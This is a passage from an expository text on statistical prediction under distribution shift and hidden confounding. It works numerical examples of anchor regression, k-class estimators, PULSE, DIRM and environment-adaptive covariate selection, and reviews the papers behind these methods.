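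The link from H to the outcome can change too. For example, a better treatment for older patients might make age matter less for survival. Least squares has a higher risk than the causal predictor once the weight of H in Y falls below 1, half its training value. If age stopped affecting survival, the weight would be 0, the causal risk 1 and the least-squares risk 2.33. If the weight changed sign, to −2, the causal risk would be 5 and the least-squares risk 9, the same as when the other link changes sign.

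*Feature salience* (2026), a paper on methods for explaining model predictions, argues that confounded associations can be very stable if both links from the confounder are natural phenomena that hold across populations. If the links are biological mechanisms, one might expect the model to transfer to other demographic groups. Age seems to be a mixed case. Arteries stiffen with age in patients at every hospital, but how aggressively doctors treat the resulting high blood pressure depends on local practice. It is therefore useful to ask what maintains each link in a confounded association. A comparison on 16 real prediction tasks, discussed later, gives some idea of how often such links hold.

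### A shift in the outcome

Adding a constant d to Y raises both risks by d². Y does not affect X in this model, so the inputs to both predictors carry no information about the shift.

This changes if an input is an effect of the outcome. In another example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the task is to predict a city's economic output from its pollution levels. Economic output differs between the training periods, and this affects pollution. They consider it unwise here to protect against shifts in pollution, and would rather protect against shifts in economic output.

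A minimal version, without a hidden confounder, has Y = d + noise and X = Y + noise, with d = 0 in training. X has no effect on Y, so the causal predictor ignores it and always predicts 0, with risk 1 + d². Least squares predicts X/2 and has risk 0.5 + 0.25d². If X is pollution and Y is output, pollution helps predict output even though cutting pollution would not change output in this model.

### When a proxy helps

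The argument also applies to proxies, such as the pension record in the heart failure example, which the causal predictor would ignore. Zuo and Wang mention as examples laboratory measurements that reflect an unmeasured physiological state, and survey answers that reflect unmeasured preferences or local conditions. They point out that a change in how people measure or report a proxy can weaken its connection to what it reflects.

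Their running example, introduced earlier, makes the trade-off exact:

```
Y = H + X + noise
Z = H - X + noise
```

In training, the regression on X alone, which is also the causal predictor here, has error H + (noise in Y) and risk 2. The regression on both inputs predicts 1.5X + 0.5Z, and its error is

```
0.5H + (noise in Y) - 0.5(noise in Z)
```

Using the proxy halves the contribution of H and adds half of the proxy's own noise, which gives a training risk of 1.5. The effect of every shift in the model depends on how it changes these terms.

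| Change from training | Risk with X only | Risk with X and Z | Z helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Mean of H becomes s | 2 + s² | 1.5 + 0.25s² | Always |
| Variance of H becomes v | 1 + v | 1.25 + 0.25v | If v is above 1/3 |
| Noise added to X | 2 | 1.5 | Always |
| Noise with variance w added to Z | 2 | 1.5 + 0.25w | If w is below 2 |
| Constant d added to Z | 2 | 1.5 + 0.25d² | If d is between −1.41 and 1.41 |
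| Weight of H in Z becomes −1 | 2 | 3.5 | No |

The noise in Z has variance 1 in training, so including Z helps until its noise variance has tripled. A mean shift in H makes Z more valuable. If the mean of H shifts by s and noise of variance w is added to Z, including Z helps as long as w is below 2 + 3s². A shift of 1 therefore raises the limit on added noise variance from 2 to 5. Noise added to X doesn't change either risk, because X cancels out of both errors.

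These thresholds assume that nothing disturbed the proxy in the training data. Zuo and Wang derive the general rule for training data pooled from several environments. The weight on Z is then

```
weight on Z = (variance of H) / (variance of H + average noise variance in Z)
```

where the variance of H includes any differences in its mean between environments. Suppose that some of the training hospitals had unreliable pension records, so that the noise variance in Z averaged 3 instead of 1, while H still had variance 1. The weight on Z would be 0.25 instead of 0.5. The proxy would lower the risk by only 0.375 in an undisturbed hospital, but it would go on helping until the added noise had variance 6. Training on varied data thus gives some protection without anyone dropping an input.

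A noisy proxy therefore does harm only because its weight is out of date. With added noise of variance 2, the old weight of 0.5 is no better than ignoring Z, whereas the best weight, 0.25, gives a risk of 1.75. Some positive weight would lower the risk however noisy Z became, but finding the right one requires information about the new population.

*Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (Oberst, Thams and colleagues, 2021) uses noisy proxies to make linear predictions robust to interventions on unobserved variables. With one proxy, the strength of intervention the method protects against depends on the proxy's measurement noise, which generally cannot be determined from the training data. With a second proxy, one can set that strength to a known value.

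Zuo and Wang tested the running example in simulations with three kinds of environment. The first kind shifted the mean of H by up to 4, the second added noise to X, and the third added noise to Z. The noise had a standard deviation of up to 4. They fitted each regression to pooled training data from all three kinds. Averaged over 60 test environments, the regression on X alone had a mean squared error of 3.38, compared with 2.29 for the regression on X and Z. Including the proxy Z reduced the average error even though a third of the environments added noise to it, some of them a lot. This average depends on the mix of shifts they chose, and with enough environments like the worst of the third kind, the regression on X alone would have the lower error.

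### When a proxy reverses

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates the last row of the table, in which the link from the hidden variable to the proxy changes sign. One input carries information about the main cause of the outcome, and the other is a proxy for another hidden cause. After the reversal, the error of a regression on both inputs was about 18 times its training error. More training data did not reduce this ratio, because the regression had correctly estimated an association that then reversed. The causal predictor's error stayed about the same.

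The ratio of 18 is relative to the model's own training error, which was low because the proxy was informative. A predictor without the proxy never has an error that low. In the paper's equations, the second hidden cause adds 1 to the risk of a predictor that ignores the proxy. After the reversal, it adds 1 + 3b to the risk of the full regression, where b is the weight on the proxy and is less than 1. The full regression's risk is therefore less than four times that of the causal predictor, which is still a serious failure but a much smaller ratio than 18.

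### Why no fixed set of inputs is best

In the running example, a method cannot use only the inputs whose relation to the outcome is stable, because a shift in the mean of H leaves none. If the mean of H moves by s, the average of Y at a given X moves by s, and the average of Y at a given X and Z moves by s/2. An invariance test that detects these changes would reject both X alone and X with Z. Zuo and Wang note that a method which then predicts the overall average of Y has a higher risk in every environment than the regression on X alone.

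The relation that includes the proxy is unstable, but it changes only half as much. In *Causal Information Splitting*, Mazaheri, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) generalize this observation to a setting where all causes and effects of the outcome are hidden and the data contain only proxies for them. No set of inputs is invariant there, so they look for inputs with low context sensitivity, which is the amount of information the environment still adds about the outcome once the inputs are known. In a simplified model where each link either transmits its information intact or loses it, adding proxies for a hidden cause lowers context sensitivity, even though each proxy's relation to the outcome is unstable.

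Proxies for a hidden effect of the outcome can make a model less accurate when the distribution shifts. In a US census example from Mazaheri and colleagues, one input is whether a person has Medicaid, public health insurance for people with low incomes. Medicaid status depends on income, but also on eligibility rules, which a government can change. If the rules change, a model that predicts income from Medicaid status will make errors it would have avoided without that input. Some proxies mix information about a stable hidden variable with information about an unstable one. The researchers try to extract the stable part by training on additional prediction tasks. On census data that the COVID-19 pandemic had shifted, this improved income predictions in most of the states they tested.

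Knowing which inputs are proxies for causes is not enough to choose one set of inputs for every environment. In Zuo and Wang's example, Z is a proxy for a cause of Y, and the model should keep Z if H shifts but drop it if Z becomes noisy enough. A modeler can choose the inputs separately for each new environment, but some shifts that call for opposite choices look the same in the input data.

Nor can a cautious choice of weights cover every case. Write the prediction as (1 + b)X + bZ, where b is the weight on the proxy. If the mean of H moves by s and a constant d is added to Z, the error is

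```
(1 - b)H + (noise in Y) - b(noise in Z) - bd
```

With b = 0, changes in Z have no effect but the full shift in H remains, while with b = 1, H cancels but the full change in Z remains. Any other weight leaves some of both. So if H and Z can each shift by any amount, the worst-case risk is unlimited for every weight, including the causal predictor's weight of zero.

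## The case for a compromise: anchor regression and related methods

In the numerical model, the causal predictor is worst-case optimal when X can shift by any amount, and least squares is worst-case optimal when X shifts by at most 1. Many shifts may fall between these two cases. If X shifts by 1.8, a predictor with coefficient 1.38 has risk 4.24, compared with 5 for the causal predictor and 4.66 for least squares. This predictor uses some of the information X carries about H, and makes smaller errors than least squares when X shifts a lot.

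Nobody knows in advance that the shift will be 1.8, so the methods in this section use the differences between training environments as a guide to future shifts.

### How anchor regression works

Anchor regression, the method of Rothenhäusler and colleagues, needs an anchor variable in the training data, such as the batch label A. It divides each prediction error Y − bX into the average error in that batch, which A predicts, and the remainder, which A does not predict. It then chooses the coefficient b that minimizes

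```
average of (error not predicted by A)² + γ × average of (error predicted by A)²
```

The user sets γ to any nonnegative number. X and Y are centered to have mean zero. If the anchor A is a quantity rather than a label, a linear regression on A replaces the batch averages.

With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the result is least squares. With γ = 0, only differences within batches matter. This is the same as removing the variation that A explains from both X and Y before the regression, and it gives a coefficient of 2 in the numerical model. As γ goes to infinity, the errors must become uncorrelated with A, and the result is two-stage least squares, with a coefficient of 1.

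Ordinary regression software can do the computation. For each sample, the analyst multiplies the parts of X and Y that A predicts by √γ, leaves the rest unchanged, and runs least squares on the result. With γ = 5, this moves the batch averages 2.24 times as far from the overall average as they were in the original data. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe the transformed data as artificial data from a more strongly perturbed population. The coefficient from this regression is valid, but the standard errors and p-values are not. As with two-stage least squares, prediction in the new population does not require a batch label.

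### A guarantee for bounded shifts

The theorem behind the method assumes a linear structural causal model. The anchor adds something to one or more of the equations, a future shift v does the same, and the noise keeps its distribution. For every b, the penalized loss above then equals the largest risk over all shifts that satisfy

```
v vᵀ ≤ γ M E[A Aᵀ] Mᵀ
```

M contains the direct effects of the anchors on X, Y and H. The inequality between matrices means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. The set contains shifts in the directions that the anchors moved the training data, up to √γ times their typical size in that data. Minimizing the penalized loss therefore gives the coefficient with the smallest worst-case error over this set.

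The proof is short. In a linear model, the prediction error is a weighted sum of the noise terms plus a weighted sum of the shifts, with weights w that depend on b. The noise has mean zero and is unrelated to the shift, so

```
risk = E[(w · noise)²] + (w · v)²
```

In training, the shift term is the part of the error that A predicts, and the noise term is the rest. Over the allowed set, the largest value of (w · v)² is γ times its training average, so the largest total equals the penalized loss.

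In the numerical model, A predicts only the part (1 − b)A of the error. The loss is therefore

```
(3 - b)² + (1 - b)² + 1 + γ(1 - b)²
```

This is the risk when X shifts by t, with t² replaced by γ. It is smallest at b = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). With γ = 5, the coefficient is 9/7, or about 1.29, and the risk under a shift of t is 4.02 + 0.082t².

| γ | Coefficient | Risk at t = 0 | Risk at t = 1 (as in training) | Risk at t = 2.24 | Risk at t = 5 |
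|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 28 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 14.33 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
| 25 | 1.07 | 4.71 | 4.72 | 4.74 | 4.85 |
| Infinity (causal) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Compared with least squares, anchor regression with γ = 5 has a risk that is 0.44 higher on the training data but 8.27 lower when the shift t is 5. Its risk is lower than that of least squares once |t| exceeds about 1.48, and lower than that of the causal predictor until |t| reaches about 3.46, even though its guarantee only covers shifts up to 2.24. In this model, anchor regression does better than the causal predictor as long as t² is below 2γ + 2, so it remains the better choice even if someone somewhat underestimates the shift when choosing γ.

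The guarantee does not cover other kinds of shift. If the link from H to X reverses, the coefficient 9/7 has risk 6.39, compared with 5 for the causal predictor and 9 for least squares. If the mean of H rises by s, the coefficient's risk is 4.10 + 2.94s², which exceeds the least-squares risk of 3.67 + 1.78s² at every s. This happens because the batches differed only in X, so the method guards against shifts in X rather than in H.

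### Anchors that act on H or Y

Unlike an instrument, an anchor may act directly on H or Y. When it does, the estimate no longer approaches the causal effect as γ grows, but the theorem still holds. The user need not know which variables the anchor affects, because the computation uses only how X and Y vary with A.

If the batches differ instead in the hidden confounder, so that H = A + noise and X = H + noise, the part of the error that A predicts is (3 − b)A, and the anchor regression coefficient is (4 + 3γ)/(2 + γ). The coefficient rises from 2 at γ = 0 to 2.33 for least squares (γ = 1), 2.71 at γ = 5 and 3 in the limit. If H shifts by t in the new population, the risk with γ = 5 is again 4.02 + 0.082t², while the causal predictor's is 5 + 4t². Increasing γ therefore moves the coefficient toward the causal one when the batches differ in X and away from it when they differ in H. This is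 an advantage over choosing one of the two extremes, provided that future shifts affect the same variable as the training shifts did.

The anchor can also act on the outcome, as when economic output differs between periods and affects pollution. If Y = A + noise and X = Y + noise, anchor regression's coefficient on X is (1 + γ)/(2 + γ), which approaches 1 as γ grows, although the causal coefficient is 0. If A acts on Y and Y has no effect on X, the inputs contain no information about the shift. The part of the error that A predicts is then the same for every b, so changing γ doesn't change the estimate.

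An anchor may move several variables at once. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example in which a single anchor moves an input by 1 whenever it moves H by 2. The guarantee then covers only shifts in that proportion. A second anchor that moves the input alone would extend the guarantee to other combinations. Adding anchors protects against more kinds of shift, but an anchor for a shift that never happens again makes the predictor needlessly conservative.

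Varying γ can also provide evidence about confounding. If the coefficients are the same at γ = 0 and in the limit of large γ, they are the same at every value in between. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that there is then no hidden confounding and the coefficients are causal, provided that an anchor moves every input and no effects cancel exactly. In the numerical model, the two settings give coefficients of 2 and 1, so the test correctly does not rule out hidden confounding. Rothenhäusler and colleagues also used a weaker version of the test to rank associations between genes in 13 human tissues. Its top-ranked associations in one tissue were more likely to reappear in another than those of the lasso, a standard regression method that sets many coefficients to zero.

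Most of this theory is for linear models. Rothenhäusler and colleagues define a nonlinear version with the same penalty, but only conjecture that it behaves similarly.

### K-class estimators and PULSE

Econometricians have used formulas of this kind since the 1950s to estimate causal effects. The k-class estimators, which Henri Theil introduced in 1958, include ordinary and two-stage least squares as special cases. Jakobsen and Peters (2022), in *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE*, show that for a parameter κ of at least 0 and below 1 these estimators minimize

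```
least-squares loss + κ/(1 - κ) × two-stage least-squares loss
```

This corresponds to anchor regression with γ = 1/(1 − κ), so κ = 0.8 gives γ = 5. Estimating the causal effect requires κ to approach 1 as the sample grows, since otherwise the estimate converges to a different value. For prediction, a fixed κ below 1 can be an advantage. Jakobsen and Peters prove that the estimate then converges to the worst-case optimal coefficient for bounded shifts in the anchors, even when the data do not determine the causal effect.

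PULSE, described earlier, is also a k-class estimator, and it chooses κ by testing whether the anchor is correlated with the errors. It can use coefficients other than the least-squares ones, which methods that search over subsets of inputs cannot. In the numerical model, the errors are correlated with A whether X is left out or included with its least-squares coefficient, so a subset search finds no acceptable subset, while PULSE can return a coefficient closer to 1.

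PULSE gives more protection as the sample grows, whatever shifts are likely. In a rough calculation for the numerical model, with a test at the 5% level and no sampling noise in the estimates, the least-squares coefficient of 1.67 passes with 30 samples. The coefficient has to fall to about 1.39 with 100 samples and to about 1.13 with 1,000. This makes sense for estimating a causal effect, which PULSE does consistently when the instrument is valid. But the best coefficient for prediction depends on how far X will shift, which is unrelated to the number of training patients.

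### Equal gradients instead of equal averages

With a batch label as the anchor, the only differences between batches that anchor regression uses are differences in averages. In the earlier example of two hospitals, Y = X + 2H + noise and X = H + noise, and the noise in X has variance 1 at one hospital and 3 at the other. Every variable averages zero at both hospitals, so anchor regression returns the pooled least-squares coefficient of 5/3 whatever γ is.

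Bellot and van der Schaar use a property that can detect such differences. The gradient of the loss is the rate at which the expected squared error changes as a coefficient changes, and for the prediction bX it is −2E[X(Y − bX)]. Least squares makes this zero on the pooled data. The causal coefficient does not, because its error contains H, which is correlated with X. But if the confounding is the same in every environment, the gradient at the causal coefficient is the same too. At the two hospitals, the average of X times the error is

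```
hospital 1:  2 + 2(1 - b)
hospital 2:  2 + 4(1 - b)
```

These are equal only at b = 1, where both are 2. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) would need both to be zero.

Their method, Derivative Invariant Risk Minimization (DIRM), minimizes

```
average loss + λ × variance of the gradient between environments
```

For the two hospitals, the coefficient is 1 + 2/(3 + 4λ). It is 5/3 when λ = 0, 9/7 when λ = 1, and approaches 1 as λ grows. The method therefore gives the same range of coefficients as anchor regression did in the numerical model, but uses a difference in spread.

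Bellot and van der Schaar compared the equal-gradients condition with three other methods in the earlier simulation with a hidden confounder. Risk extrapolation (REx) penalizes differences between environments in the loss itself.

| Method | Weight on X1, an effect of Y | Weight on X2, a cause of Y |
|---|---|---|
| True causal weights | 0 | 1 |
| ERM | 0.91 | −1.02 |
| IRM | 0.75 | −0.76 |
| REx | 0.14 | 0.62 |
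| Equal gradients | 0.01 | 0.95 |

Equal gradients came very close to the causal weights. (The equations printed in the paper would make Y zero for everyone once the confounder is switched on, so the simulation presumably used slightly different ones.)

The paper's guarantee concerns mixtures of the training environments. The weights in a mixture add up to 1, but each can be as low as −η, and negative weights allow extrapolation. If average blood pressure is 130 at one hospital and 140 at another, weights of −1 and 2 describe a population with an average of 150. Bellot and van der Schaar prove that the largest loss over all such mixtures is at most the sum of three terms:

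- the average training loss
- a multiple of the largest difference between one environment's gradient and the average gradient
- a multiple of the largest difference between one environment's average of Y² and the overall average, which no choice of model can change

Both multiples grow with η. This result is weaker than the anchor regression theorem, which gives the worst-case risk exactly, because the worst-case loss here could be far below the bound. The method also replaces the largest difference in gradients with a variance to make the optimization easier.

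Like anchor regression, DIRM can protect against changes in H or Y if the training environments differ in them. Bellot and van der Schaar ran three further simulations in which the two training environments differed in the mean of the noise in X1, the mean of H, or the mean of the noise in Y. They then increased the same shift to five times its training size. The error of DIRM with a very large λ stayed stable in all three simulations, while the causal predictor's error stayed stable only when the shift was in the noise in X1.

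Stability under a shift in H does not mean the method has found the causal effect. If the two hospitals have equal noise in X but H varies more at one, the gradients are equal only at b = 3, the coefficient that the search for unchanged residuals also accepted.

### Noisy measurements of the anchor

The variable that moves the data may itself be unrecorded. Oberst and colleagues give the example of socioeconomic status, which affects both current health and later outcomes and varies from place to place. Suppose the training data contain only a noisy measurement of it, W = A + noise. Using W in place of A gives less protection than the user intended. If A has variance 1, the guarantee covers shifts with

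```
t² ≤ 1 + (γ - 1) × ρ
```

where ρ is the share of the variance of W that comes from A. With γ = 5 and ρ = 0.4, the bound on t² is 2.6 instead of 5. In the numerical model, the coefficient would be 1.43 instead of 1.29.

Someone who knew ρ could compensate by choosing a larger γ, but if the user assumes ρ is 0.4 and the true share is lower, the predictor is less robust than planned. With several anchors, the noise can also distort which shifts the predictor is protected against. In one simulation, one anchor moved the causes of Y and another moved its effects, and the second anchor was measured with much more noise. The effects of Y then seemed more stable than they were, so the method gave them too much weight.

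The second measurement solves the problem if its noise is independent of the first's. With one measurement, the penalty divides by the variance of W, which the noise inflates. Oberst and colleagues instead divide by the covariance of the two measurements, which independent noise does not change. Both measurements have to respond to every direction in which the anchors vary. If one records only income and the other only education, neither can be used to estimate the other's noise.

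Targeted anchor regression is meant for users who expect a particular shift. Ordinary anchor regression protects equally against a rise and a fall in A. The targeted version takes an expected mean and variance for A and minimizes the risk under that shift. In a simulation, it did better than both least squares and ordinary anchor regression when the expected shift occurred, and worse on the training distribution.

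### Avoiding the inputs that have changed

If inputs from the new population are available before any outcomes, they can replace the anchor as a guide to what has shifted. Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang (2026), in *Learning When the Concept Shifts*, assume that only the distribution of the hidden confounder differs between the two populations. The variances and covariances of the inputs then change only in the directions in which the confounder acts on them. The method looks for a few combinations of inputs that predict the outcome in training and have similar variances and covariances in both populations. A parameter η sets the penalty for a difference. (It has nothing to do with the η in the bound for DIRM.)

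As η grows, the training error rises and the gap between the errors in the two populations tends to shrink. The error in the new population is the training error plus this gap, so it can be U-shaped, lowest at a moderate η. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues found this pattern most clearly when they predicted the area burned by summer forest fires from data for the rest of the year, and the quality of red wine from data on white wine.

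The condition under which avoiding the changed inputs helps is quite restrictive, however. Take the case of a confounded input that has no causal effect, where the confounder and the noise in the input both have variance 1 in training. Dropping this input gives a lower risk in the new population than least squares only if the confounder's variance falls below 1/3. If the confounder's variance rises, dropping this input never helps, because the input becomes more informative about the confounder. Dropping an input can then help only if the input also has a causal effect in the opposite direction to the confounding. Yet the method is derived from a risk bound that assumes the inputs vary more in the new population.

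The method did better on real data than this condition might suggest. With η and the other settings chosen by rules of thumb, it had a lower error than least squares on the forest fire, wine and bicycle rental data. Some other settings gave a higher error than least squares on the fire and rental data.

### Shifts in directions the training data never showed

Suppose the training hospitals differ in their patients' blood pressure but not in body mass index, and the patients at the next hospital are heavier. Anchor regression with the hospital label as the anchor is not trained to limit the effect of this shift, however large γ is. Bellot and van der Schaar acknowledge the same limitation for DIRM.

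Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, ask how well any method could do in this situation. In their linear model, environments differ by shifts added to the inputs, and the confounding stays the same. The training data determine the causal coefficients only in the directions in which the inputs shifted, so many causal models fit the data equally well but imply different risks for a shift in a new direction. The worst-case risk is therefore partially identified, meaning that the data only narrow it to a range of values. They propose minimizing the largest risk over the possible shifts and all the causal models that fit. This largest risk would be infinite without some limit on the causal coefficients, so the user has to supply one.

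Suppose a model's only input is body mass index, which it gives a weight b, and the causal coefficient β of body mass index could be anything from −1 to 1. If body mass index shifts by s, the prediction is off by an extra (β − b)s, which in the worst case adds (1 + |b|)²s² to the risk. This is 2.25s² with a weight of 0.5 and s² with a weight of zero. A weight equal to β would add nothing, but β cannot be learned from these data.

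For a large enough shift in new directions, the best predictor in this sense gives those directions no weight, which is called abstaining. For smaller shifts, the predictor keeps some of their weight. Anchor regression is optimal only in the limit of very small new shifts. For larger ones, its worst-case risk generally grows faster than the best achievable risk, much as the risk of least squares does.

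This standard is pessimistic. If the true coefficient of body mass index were 0.5, a weight of 0.5 would have been safe, and dropping the input would have made the model worse both in training and after the shift. The answer also depends on the limit the user chooses for the causal coefficients. A clinical trial that measured the effect of weight loss could narrow the range and make abstaining unnecessary.

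Kostin and colleagues tested the predictor on single-cell gene expression data, where the shifts came from experiments that disabled one gene at a time. They predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. They trained on undisturbed cells plus cells in which one of the three was disabled, and tested on mixtures that included cells with another of the three disabled. When the test data contained only the kind of shift seen in training, the best methods were anchor regression and a related method that uses differences in both averages and variances. As the share of new shifts grew, these methods fell further behind Kostin and colleagues' predictor.

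### Choosing γ

Someone who can guess the size of future shifts can set γ directly. For example, γ = 4 protects against shifts up to twice as large as the typical training shift. If the shifts in old and new environments come from the same normal distribution, γ can also be set by choosing which percentile of error across new environments to minimize. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that γ = 2.71 minimizes the 90th percentile and γ = 3.84 minimizes the 95th.

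Because real data are rarely so regular, they recommend fitting the model with several values of γ and cross-validating by holding out whole environments. The chosen γ is the one that minimizes a high quantile of the errors across held-out environments, such as the 90th percentile. In 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., with each day as an environment, the best γ for the 90th percentile of daily error was about 2, which lowered that percentile by about 10% compared with least squares. For the fifth percentile, which reflects the easiest days to predict, the best γ was about 0.35.

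Using a high quantile matters because, with many similar environments, minimizing the average held-out error would select a γ close to 1. Least squares already minimizes average error over such environments. Some data sets have too few environments for the procedure. With two batches, holding one out leaves a single batch in which A is constant, so every γ gives the same coefficient.

Even well-designed validation can test only the sizes and directions of shift that the training environments contain. In the gene expression data, validation on the gene disabled in the training set would have favored anchor regression, which was no longer the best choice when other genes were disabled.

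Oberst and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they predicted air pollution in five Chinese cities. They held out one season at a time in each city, for 20 cases in total, and used temperature as a noisy measurement of whatever changes between seasons. To choose the strength of the penalty, they trained on two of the remaining three seasons and tested on the third. This procedure selected no penalty (ordinary least squares) in 11 cases and the strongest available penalty in the other 9. Data from three seasons evidently provided little information about how much protection the fourth would need, and a winter is likely to be colder than anything in the other three seasons.

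In the 9 cases with a penalty, the squared error averaged 0.531, compared with 0.537 for least squares, and was lower in 6 of the 9. Targeted anchor regression, which used the mean and variance of temperature in the held-out season, lowered the average to 0.525. It did better than least squares in 8 cases and was worse by 0.001 in the other.

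## The case for adapting to each new population

Most of the methods so far produce one predictor and use it everywhere. But a hospital that adopts a model of three-year survival already has its patients' blood pressure and body mass index on file, years before it can check the model's predictions. These unlabeled data, which contain inputs without outcomes, can still show how the new patients differ from the training patients, and the predictor could change accordingly.

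With a hidden confounder, the relation between X and Y can change from one population to another, so the best predictor for one hospital is generally not the best for another. The causal predictor and anchor regression limit the error from using one predictor everywhere. The methods in this section instead estimate the best predictor for each population.

### When pooling reverses a relation

Reddy and colleagues argue that when the distribution of a hidden confounder H shifts, a model has to learn relationships specific to each environment. They illustrate this with simulated environments that differ greatly in the mean of H. Y rises with X within each environment, but a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downward, an instance of Simpson's paradox. IRM, REx and a method that minimizes the error in the worst training environment behaved similarly.

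A small example with two hospitals of equal size shows how this happens:

```
H = m + noise
X = H + noise
Y = X - 1.5H + noise
```

Let m be 0 at the first hospital and 10 at the second. The slope of Y on X is 0.25 within each hospital. The average of X is 10 higher at the second hospital than at the first, while the average of Y is 5 lower, and the least-squares slope for the pooled data is −0.44.

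As a remedy, Reddy and colleagues try giving the regression summary statistics of X in each environment, such as its mean, standard deviation and quantiles, as extra inputs. In the two-hospital example, the mean is enough, and the regression becomes 0.25 times the patient's X minus 0.75 times the hospital's average X. At a third hospital with m = 20, this is still the best possible prediction from X, with a risk of 2.13 compared with 3.78 for the pooled line. It requires no outcomes from that hospital.

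Despite its reversed slope, the pooled line predicts an average outcome of −9.2 at the third hospital, close to the true average of −10. But it ranks the patients within every hospital in the wrong order. The causal predictor would rank them correctly but overestimate the third hospital's average outcome by 22.5, because it relies on H keeping its training average. Reddy and colleagues compare using summary statistics to adjusting for a confounder, but the slope of 0.25 is not the causal effect, which is 1. The hospital's average accounts for differences in H between hospitals but doesn't remove the confounding within each hospital.

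In the simulations, summary statistics were also not enough to match a model with access to H. Adding a proxy for H lowered the error further. With neural networks and boosted trees on nonlinear data, the proxy again brought the largest gains.

### An argument from information theory

To make the point general, Reddy and colleagues use mutual information, written I(·;·), which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let E be the environment, F the features that a model computes from its inputs, and Ŷ its prediction. They show that

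```
I(Y; Ŷ) = I(F; Y | E) - I(F; Y | Ŷ)
          + ½ [I(F; E) - I(F; E | Y)]
          + ½ [I(Y; E) - I(Y; E | F)]
```

The first term measures how much the features reveal about the outcome within an environment. The second measures the information about the outcome that the features contain but the prediction does not use. The terms in brackets measure how the features, the outcome and the relation between them vary across environments.

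Invariance methods act mainly on the terms in brackets. IRM, for example, is designed to reduce I(F; E | Y), the information that the features carry about the environment once the outcome is known. A feature with the same value for every patient would reduce it to zero but would predict nothing, so the features also have to predict the outcome within each environment.

Reddy and colleagues then make the stronger claim that the brackets cancel, leaving only the first two terms, if H affects both X and Y and the inputs are either all causes or all effects of the outcome. Their proof does not establish this in general. When the inputs are causes, they assume that the first bracket is at most zero and the second at least zero. But the two brackets are always equal, because both equal I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | E). Both assumptions can therefore hold only if both brackets are zero, which is what the theorem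 was supposed to show. In the two-hospital example, both brackets are positive, because X nearly always reveals which hospital a patient is in, and the hospital is informative about Y.

Adapting to each new population also has a simpler justification. The predictors that may use both X and the environment include all those that use X alone, so the best of them has an average risk no higher than that of the best predictor from X alone. But learning how to use the environment is difficult when the new one has no outcome data.

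### Choosing inputs for each population

Zuo and Wang adapt only the choice of inputs. Their method, environment-adaptive covariate selection (EACS), has four training steps:

1. Fit a separate regression on each candidate subset of the inputs, using the pooled training data. These regressions form a library and do not change afterwards.
2. Summarize each training environment by a few numbers computed from its inputs, such as standard deviations and correlations.
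3. Measure the risk of every regression in the library in every training environment.
4. Train a rule that takes an environment's summary and returns one of the regressions, or a weighted average of several, so that the average risk over the training environments is as low as possible.

In a new population, the user computes the summary and applies the rule. The fourth step uses the risks of all the regressions, not just the identity of the best one, so choosing wrongly between two nearly equal regressions does little harm in training.

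Their running example, in which Y = X + H + noise and Z = H − X + noise, shows why a summary of the inputs can be enough. Noise added to X raises the variances of X and Z by the same amount, and a shift in the mean of H changes neither. Noise added to Z raises only the variance of Z, so it widens the difference between the two variances, which is 2 in undisturbed data. If the regression on both inputs gives Z a weight of 0.5 and the mean of H has not moved, dropping the proxy Z lowers the risk once the difference exceeds 4.

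In the simulation described earlier, with 60 test environments, the rule was a small decision tree whose inputs were the two standard deviations and the correlation between X and Z. EACS had a mean squared error of 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always using Z and 3.38 for never using it. Most of the improvement over the regression on X alone came from using the proxy at all, and a smaller part came from choosing when to drop it.

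EACS must be trained on environments in which some shifts disrupt the proxy. When Zuo and Wang removed all shifts from the training data, its error was 2.42, the same as for always using Z. But the training shifts could be weaker than those in the test data. With training shifts half as large as the largest test shifts, the error was 2.10.

The method can also do worse than a fixed choice. With only five training environments for each kind of shift and very noisy training outcomes, EACS had an error of 2.80, compared with 2.49 for always using Z. When the summary contained only the standard deviation of X, which does not indicate whether Z has become noisy, EACS had an error of 2.36. The theoretical guarantee assumes that the new environment is a random draw from the same collection as the training environments, and it compares EACS only with the best rule that uses the same summary.

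Users do not need to know which inputs are causes. Those who do know can require the rule to keep these inputs, which lowered the error in the simulations when outcomes were noisy and training data was scarce. This can make predictions worse if a known cause is correlated with a hidden one, because its weight then includes some confounding and the rule cannot drop that input. EACS also needs a batch of patients from the new population, so it cannot make a prediction for a new hospital's first patient.

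### Letting every coefficient change

A contextual predictor adapts much more freely. It receives the environment's summary u together with the inputs, and each coefficient can change with the summary. With a single input and a single summary number, a linear version is

```
prediction = a + bX + cu + dXu
```

so the coefficient on X is b + du.

This freedom helps when the best coefficients change gradually. In the running example, the best weight on Z falls as Z becomes noisier. The contextual predictor can learn to lower that weight smoothly, while EACS can only choose or average regressions with fixed weights. In the reference setting, the contextual predictor's error was 1.81, compared with 2.11 for EACS.

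Zuo and Wang then added inputs unrelated to the outcome and reduced the largest shift in the training data from its reference value of 4, while the test shifts still went up to 4.

| Setting | EACS | Contextual predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2.11 | 1.81 |
| 4 irrelevant inputs | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 5 irrelevant inputs | 2.14 | 2.35 |
| 8 irrelevant inputs | 2.15 | 3.02 |
| Training shifts up to 2.4 | 2.08 | 2.14 |
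| Training shifts up to 2 | 2.11 | 2.36 |
| Training shifts up to 0.8 | 2.37 | 2.63 |
| No training shifts | 2.42 | 3.45 |

Counting coefficients explains the effect of irrelevant inputs. With X and Z alone, the summary has three numbers, which gives six products of an input and a summary number. With eight more inputs, the summary has 10 standard deviations and 45 correlations, which gives 550 products, and the predictor has to learn their coefficients from 60 training environments. The library of EACS also grows, from 4 regressions to 1,024, but each can be estimated well from the pooled data.

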